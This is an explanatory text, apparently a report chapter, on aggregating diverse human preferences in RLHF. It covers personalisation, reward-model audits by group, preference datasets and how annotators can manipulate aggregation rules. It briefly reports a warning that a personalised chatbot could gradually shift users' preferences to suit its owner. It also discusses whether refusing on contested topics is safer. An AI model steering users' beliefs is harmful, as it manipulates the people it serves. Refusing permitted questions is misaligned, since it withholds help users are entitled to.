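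Steering means giving each user the answer that fits them, which requires knowing their preference. Two populations with the same votes but different utilities show how accurate that knowledge has to be. If the larger camp gets 1 from A and 0.1 from B, while the smaller gets 0 and 0.3, always writing A yields an average utility of 0.60. Matching each user correctly with probability q yields

0.06 + 0.66q

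which is better only if q is above 82%. In the other population, where the larger camp likes B almost as much as A, q has to exceed 87% to beat always writing B. A chatbot that guesses from a user's writing style and is right 70% of the time would serve people worse on average than a good default. A single direct question that people answer reliably 90% of the time would serve them better in both populations.

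Asking the user for clarification is therefore often the best option when the prompt leaves the choice open, but current evaluation methods may discourage it. When Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge score answers to underspecified prompts, responses that covered several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. A developer who selects models by such scores will tend to choose one that rarely asks.

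Users can also state their preferences in advance, such as in their settings. The simplest way to act on these is to put them in the prompt, which requires no new reward model and is probably enough for preferences about length and tone. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) recommends prompts for immediate context and training for stable, long-term preferences, because prompts can't hold a full history and mainly change surface behaviour. Halpern and colleagues cite evidence that models told to adopt a viewpoint often give inconsistent or stereotyped answers.

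To meet the distributional goal, the chatbot picks a member of the ensemble at random for each request, with probability proportional to the member's weight. On the career question, it would write A 60% of the time, B 40% of the time, and C never. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues see this method as most valuable for creative work, where models otherwise repeat a few high-scoring responses. Users have no say in which member is picked, so someone who wants B still gets A most of the time.

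### Preserving vote shares with one reward

Preference matching pursues the distributional goal without an ensemble. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, which traced preference collapse to the KL penalty, proposed replacing that penalty with a bonus for varied output:

average reward + entropy of the policy

Entropy is highest when the policy spreads its probability evenly over the possible responses. At the optimum, each response's probability is proportional to exp(reward). If A and B are the only options, this gives the 60–40 split regardless of which one the base model preferred.

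The method reproduces what the reward model learned, so it helps only where that model is right. With all three responses, B outnumbers A by 51% to 38%, although most annotators prefer A, and more than one user in ten gets C, which everybody ranks below B. The calibrated ensemble avoids both problems. An entropy bonus also needs some restriction to plausible text, because without the base model to constrain it, it rewards all variety, including nonsense. Matching is therefore an option that needs few resources when BT fits the votes well and variety is welcome.

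### What personalisation can't settle

Gârbacea argues for adapting models to individual users. If 60% of annotators want direct answers and 40% want caveats, she says, a model trained on pooled labels will be direct and serve the other 40% badly. (The career question shows that pooling can also produce a model that goes against the majority's preference.) A user in the minority on tone, length and technical detail gets a poor fit on all three. Adapting to such users helps them without making anyone else worse off, and Gârbacea cites improvements of 15–30% over non-personalised models on a benchmark of personalised tasks. She answers the objection about cost by pointing to systems that serve thousands of small, user-specific adjustments from a single graphics processor.

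This argument is convincing for matters of taste, since people who want short answers lose nothing when others get long ones. It is weaker when the preference concerns what to believe. A chatbot that learns which views a user likes can keep supplying them, and it interprets and summarises articles as well as selecting them. Gârbacea warns that a system could gradually shift a user's preferences to suit the system's owner, or make current preferences so comfortable that the user never reconsiders them. The user's profile is also sensitive, since preferences about style and content can reveal a person's politics or health.

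A single shared model may also narrow what people think. Gârbacea cites a study in which heavy use of language models increased the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions by nearly 70%. She concludes that personalisation should have limits, and Halpern and colleagues point to similar calls in their survey. The small ensemble is one such limit. Its designers chose it partly to avoid tailoring every answer to one person's existing views. Another limit is to let users inspect, correct and delete what the system has inferred about them.

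Gârbacea divides behaviour into three categories. Style, format and technical level are suitable for personalisation. Value-laden topics require safeguards, such as transparency and user control. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that harms third parties should stay the same for everyone. The manager who wanted help to avoid hiring women could reasonably choose how bluntly the chatbot objects, but not whether it helps him, because helping would harm the applicants, whose preferences don't appear in his profile.

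The career question falls in the middle category. The person asking bears most of the consequences, which favours letting them choose between a recommendation and a list of considerations. But a partner or children may depend on the salary, and some users ask when they are desperate. People will disagree about where harm to others begins, as they did about A and B, and no personal reward can settle that. Gârbacea wants open and contestable deliberation to set the limits. The developer then needs written rules again, and has to settle who has the authority to approve them.

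Freedman uses personal rewards as a jury for such shared decisions. The chatbot drafts several answers, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one that everyone sees. Because the jurors supply complete rankings, the developer can use voting rules that need more than pairwise win rates. Freedman's main choice is instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first choices and isn't affected by near-duplicates. As opinions change, the developer can add new jurors by estimating their weights from a few comparisons, without retraining the basic rewards.

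Freedman tested this only on simulated annotators with the supposed moral outlooks of the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The make-up of the jury and the voting rule both substantially affected the outcome. A small jury's decision also depends partly on chance, as a small annotator panel's does, while a large jury would almost always overrule the forty per cent on the career question.

Even a fully personalised chatbot needs a default, because new and anonymous users have no profile. For them, VPL has only its prior, which covers a range of possible people but gives no basis for choosing which of them to serve. Many people never change their settings, so they get the default too. Halpern and colleagues suggest that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested topics, but they add that neutral wording can hide a bias and that frequent refusals make a system less useful.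 On the career question, B is the neutral answer, and forty per cent of annotators preferred it.

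## Checking who gains, who loses and who can manipulate the result

No answer to the career question gives every annotator their first choice. If the chatbot always writes A, 60% of annotators get their first choice and 40% get their last. If it always writes B, 40% get their first choice and 60% get their second. After choosing a rule, a developer needs to check which of these outcomes the trained model produces.

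The usual test of a reward model, its accuracy on new comparisons, can't show this. Splitting the figure by camp changes how it reads:

| Order of the scores | Accuracy overall | For the 60% who rank A first | For the 40% who rank B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 73% | 100% | 33% |
| B, A, C | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The model that ranks A first is more accurate overall, but it predicts the smaller camp's choices less accurately than chance. A developer who keeps the model with the highest overall accuracy therefore adopts majority rule without deciding to. The overall accuracy would also be 73% if the model were right 73% of the time for everybody.

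### Running the audit

The developer should first write down the intended outcome, because it determines whether a result counts as a success or a failure. For example, ranking B first reverses a 60–40 majority. This is a fault if the developer wanted to follow majorities, but it is to be expected if the developer wanted a compromise.

The test set should contain new annotators as well as new prompts, since a model may fit the people whose judgments it was trained on better than anyone else. It should also include extra members of small groups. A group that supplies 10% of 1,000 test judgments contributes only 100, so the standard error of its accuracy can be up to 5 percentage points, and more if a few people supplied most of those judgments. It is hard to decide which annotators are too unreliable to keep in the audit. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found no separate cluster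 of bad annotators in the PluriHarms data, because inconsistency varied continuously from person to person. Any cut-off is therefore partly arbitrary, and it makes sense to run the audit with more than one.

For each group, the developer should report accuracy and how often people get their first and last choices. Groups can be defined by demographics or by voting patterns, since the two camps on the career question may not differ in age, sex or country. Averages across categories can also mislead. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that leading open reward models avoided racial and religious stereotypes but preferred gender and occupational ones, and that these tendencies cancelled out in the aggregate scores. A model's rank on standard benchmarks didn't predict its gender or occupational bias. The models that avoided stereotypes most strongly preferred irrelevant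 responses to coherent stereotypical ones, so a model with a good bias score can still have a different fault.

Another useful test changes only who the prompt is about. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) swapped demographic details in prompts and had a public reward model score the identical response under both versions. The scores were systematically higher under the white and male prompts. If that gap were the same for every response, it wouldn't change the policy, because training depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt. But the reward model also gave higher scores to content tailored to the prompt, so training rewards the policy for answering different groups differently.

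Next, the developer compares the reward model's confidence with how much annotators agree within each group. Suppose the model gives A a 60% chance of beating B. This matches the population as a whole, but everyone in one group prefers A and everyone in the other prefers B. Good overall calibration therefore doesn't show that the model predicts any particular person's preferences well.

Once each test pair has several labels, the developer can easily count how often the model reverses a unanimous or majority preference. On the career question, the default fit reverses no unanimous preferences but reverses one of the two contested majority preferences. The developer should report these rates separately for prompts with mild and severe disagreement. In simulations by Nasipuri and colleagues, the standard linear fit fell further behind their own method as annotators' rankings became more dispersed,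 and an average over mostly easy prompts would hide that widening gap.

### Repeating it with other people and other responses

A result may depend on who happened to take part. To measure this, the developer draws new pools at random from the existing annotators, allowing repeats, and refits the reward each time. On the career question, the default puts B first as long as fewer than two thirds of the pool belong to the larger camp. Chance alone puts A first in about 9% of pools of 100 people and 25% of pools of 20.

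Real data can be just as sensitive. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people to talk to 21 language models and rate their replies. When they ranked the models using random samples of 100 participants, the top ten were nearly tied. They also simulated panels that each picked one model for everybody. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that suited the population badly, and all-male panels tended to leave everyone else worse off.

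In one of these comparisons, panels of 100 white Americans appeared to choose better for the US population as a whole than representative panels of the same size, but non-white participants were worse off. An audit that reported only average satisfaction would have favoured the unrepresentative panels. No model satisfied everyone. The most popular one in the US sample was the top choice only 45% of the time when people compared it with three others.

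The responses need resampling as well, and drawing again from the same model may not be enough. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one, but if the model only writes secular replies, no number of comparisons will reveal this difference.

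The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who chose among replies that reflected different values, and asked 21 language models the same questions. The models' English replies were almost entirely on the secular and individualist side, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. Four randomly sampled replies included at least one with traditional values only 15% of the time. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four replies that represent diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

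Models trained on the more varied responses also learned each set of values much better, winning around 70–90% of comparisons against the original model instead of close to chance. An AI judge both labeled the training data and decided those comparisons, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from varied responses but doesn't measure how satisfied people would be. Auditors should add responses that the base model rarely writes and check whether groups that seemed to agree still do.

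### Testing the chatbot itself

A reward model can pass all these checks and still lead to a policy that fails them. The default scores put B first on the career question, but at β = 1 the policy gives the smaller camp its last choice 38% of the time. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) shows a similar problem with image generators. Race and gender predicted the reward models' scores, and optimising images for those scores shifted the demographics of the people in them.

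The developer should therefore sample answers from the finished chatbot, at the settings users will get, and show them to new annotators from each group. For questions of opinion, survey data can supply part of the comparison. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) uses 2,088 multiple-choice questions and the distribution of people's answers in different countries, which gives 28,763 combinations of country and question. This tests whether a model can reproduce the spread of opinion in a country, but not whether people there like the advice they get.

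Bachmann and colleagues propose treating the whole deployed system as a voting rule and judging it by the axioms of social choice. One way to apply this is to change some training labels from B to A, retrain a small version of the model, and check that it writes A more often. If it writes A less often, some step between the labels and the output is reversing the effect of the annotators' choices.

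### Datasets that record who said what

Auditing results by group requires labels with identifiers, and preferably several people's judgments of the same responses. The comparison below uses figures from Zhang, Milli and colleagues and includes their own dataset, Community Alignment, and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

| | Anthropic | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
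| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Individual annotators identifiable | No | Yes, by pseudonym | Yes |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

PRISM links each rating to a survey of the participant's background and values, and includes census-matched samples from the UK and the US. Kirk and colleagues found that one model dropped seven places in the rankings among participants in Asia, while another rose seven places among those in Africa. However, participants wrote their own prompts, so such gaps can reflect what people asked about as well as what they liked. The researchers partly addressed this by identifying near-identical prompts from different people, such as "Does God exist?", and found that preferences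 still differed. All PRISM participants spoke English, and the 21 models date from 2023.

Community Alignment covers the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and annotators explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. Zhang, Milli and colleagues call it the first preference dataset in which annotators overlap on prompts, but MultiPref already had four annotators per pair. Community Alignment's ten or more is still a clear improvement. Even with ten labels, a 60–40 split has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so an auditor has to pool many prompts before comparing groups.

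*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgments from 550 people on which of two actions is better in everyday scenarios. Ten people judged each scenario, and they chose a neutral option 7% of the time. The *PLURAL* dataset (2026) covers 20 countries with 100 survey respondents each, but a language model inferred the preferences from their survey answers, so results on it partly measure how accurate those inferences are.

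Outsiders can rarely audit a commercial reward model this way. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites an analysis finding that developers of major models virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. Without that information, an outside auditor has only the chatbot's answers to work with.

### When lying pays

Audits and aggregation rules both assume that annotators report what they think. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that standard reward modelling gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences, because it implicitly aggregates them by Borda count, under which people can help their favourite option by ranking its rivals lower than they really would.

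Suppose five annotators split as in the career question, with three ranking A over B over C and two ranking B over C over A. A gets 6 Borda points, B 7 and C 2, so B wins. One of the three who want A could put B last with only one false label, that the muddled response C is better than B.

| Annotators who falsely put B last | A | B | C | How often the policy writes A, B and C at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
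| 0 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 18%, 82%, under 0.1% |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 50%, 50%, 1% |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 76%, 19%, 5% |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 76%, 5%, 19% |

A single false label raises A's share from 18% to about half. If all three annotators who prefer A lie, they gain nothing more than if only two did, and they get C, their real last choice, almost one time in five. The two who prefer B can't retaliate by ranking A last, because that is already their honest ranking.

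Rules that add up strengths of preference have the same weakness. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two annotators and two qualities, which could be directness and warmth. A balanced response has 0.5 of each quality, while a blunt one has 0.75 directness and no warmth. The first annotator values only directness and the second only warmth. If both are honest, the balanced response wins with a total value of 1 to the blunt one's 0.75. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like directness, the balanced response's total drops to 0.5 and the blunt one wins. The first annotator's true benefit then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to zero.

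Maximin training is provably open to manipulation too. Under a method that maximises average welfare, one dishonest annotator can, in the worst case, ruin the policy almost completely by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

### Why no rule is immune

A rule is strategyproof if no annotator can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if a rule always picks a single winner and at least three responses can win, it is strategyproof only if one fixed annotator decides everything. Under any other such rule, somebody can gain by lying for some set of rankings. A rule that can be manipulated on some questions can still be safe on others. Majority voting already puts A first on the career question, so the larger camp has no reason to lie and the smaller one can't change the result.

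Kleine Buening and colleagues use the theorem to show that, with k annotators, any fully strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average welfare. Suppose one annotator decides everything and slightly prefers a response that is worthless to everyone else over one that all the others love. That annotator gets nearly the same benefit either way, but the others lose everything. With 40 annotators, the group would get about 2.5% of the welfare it could have had, and collecting more data would not help.

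### Payments and medians

Developers can avoid this result by charging for influence or by making stronger assumptions about people's preferences. Many payment schemes borrow a rule from auctions: each person pays for the loss their report causes the others. In the example with directness and warmth, the first annotator pays nothing for an honest report, because the other annotator would have chosen the balanced response anyway. A dishonest report leaves the other annotator 0.5 worse off, so the first annotator pays 0.5 and keeps 0.25, half of what an honest report would have earned.

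Park and colleagues design such a scheme for annotators who divide 100% among the possible answers. They prove that annotators then do best by reporting honestly, and that the combined result maximises welfare. In principle, the scheme costs money but doesn't reduce the quality of the responses. But it has to measure how much the answer matters to each person in the same units as the payment, and richer people can more easily afford influence. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

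Their own method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, uses medians instead. The developer uses each person's labels to estimate how much weight that person puts on each feature of a response. The developer then takes the median weight for each feature and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable estimate consistent with the data. Suppose five annotators give directness weights of −1, 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. If the last one claims 10 instead of 1, the average rises from 0.14 to 1.94, while the median stays at 0.2.

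The method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can still make a lie pay. With d features and n comparisons per annotator, the possible gain shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). The guaranteed limit on lost welfare grows in proportion to

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

apart from logarithmic factors and a term for how well the data cover the possible policies. More annotators shrink the first part but enlarge the second. To keep the second part constant, a developer who doubles the number of annotators needs four times as many comparisons from each of them.

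The guarantees also require the developer to be able to adjust each feature independently, which is unrealistic if, say, more detailed answers are always longer. They also require the median to approach the average as the number of annotators grows, which doesn't happen in skewed populations. Mentioning the Pell Grant raises the average benefit, but the median customer loses slightly, so a median rule would leave the grant out however many honest customers took part. Protection against exaggeration therefore disadvantages people who really do have more at stake.

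### How likely manipulation is

The case for worrying about manipulation is mostly theoretical, resting on proofs and constructed examples. Paid annotators are probably the least likely to try it, because they seldom know which rule will combine their labels or which responses are nearly tied, and most have little to gain from the finished chatbot. They have a stronger reason to conform, since anyone who knows that the employer screens for agreement with its own researchers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, benefits from guessing what the employer wants. Such guessing also distorts the labels and makes agreement look higher than it is. A determined individual has more influence in a small team, since one of 40 contractors supplies 2.5% of the labels on average.

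Public feedback is easier to manipulate, because the people giving it use the product and may care how it behaves. Park and colleagues mention online ratings, where users can give extreme scores to pull the average towards their own view. Pairwise labels prevent extreme scores, but someone can still vote many times.

Organised groups have the clearest motive to manipulate the result, and they can coordinate. Suppose 1,000 honest people answer the career question in an open consultation, and supporters of A sign up extra accounts. If those accounts rank A over B over C, 201 are needed to put A first under the default. If they falsely rank B last, 101 are enough. Strategyproof methods give limited protection against groups, because the guarantee covers only one person lying alone. A median does limit the damage. If a fifth of participants all claim an extreme weight on some feature, the median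 moves only to the 62.5th percentile of the honest participants' weights.

Recruiting annotators at random is the easier defence against manipulation. A group that is 1% of the population will make up about 1% of a randomly selected panel, but it could make up half of the people who answer an open call. The developer can also limit how many labels each person gives, and look for annotators who repeatedly contradict near-unanimous judgments in ways that disadvantage the same kind of response. Some of these annotators will be sincere, so the pattern is a reason to retest them or ask for their reasons before removing anyone. A developer that still wants open participation can compare the result with the answers of a small random panel to the same questions.
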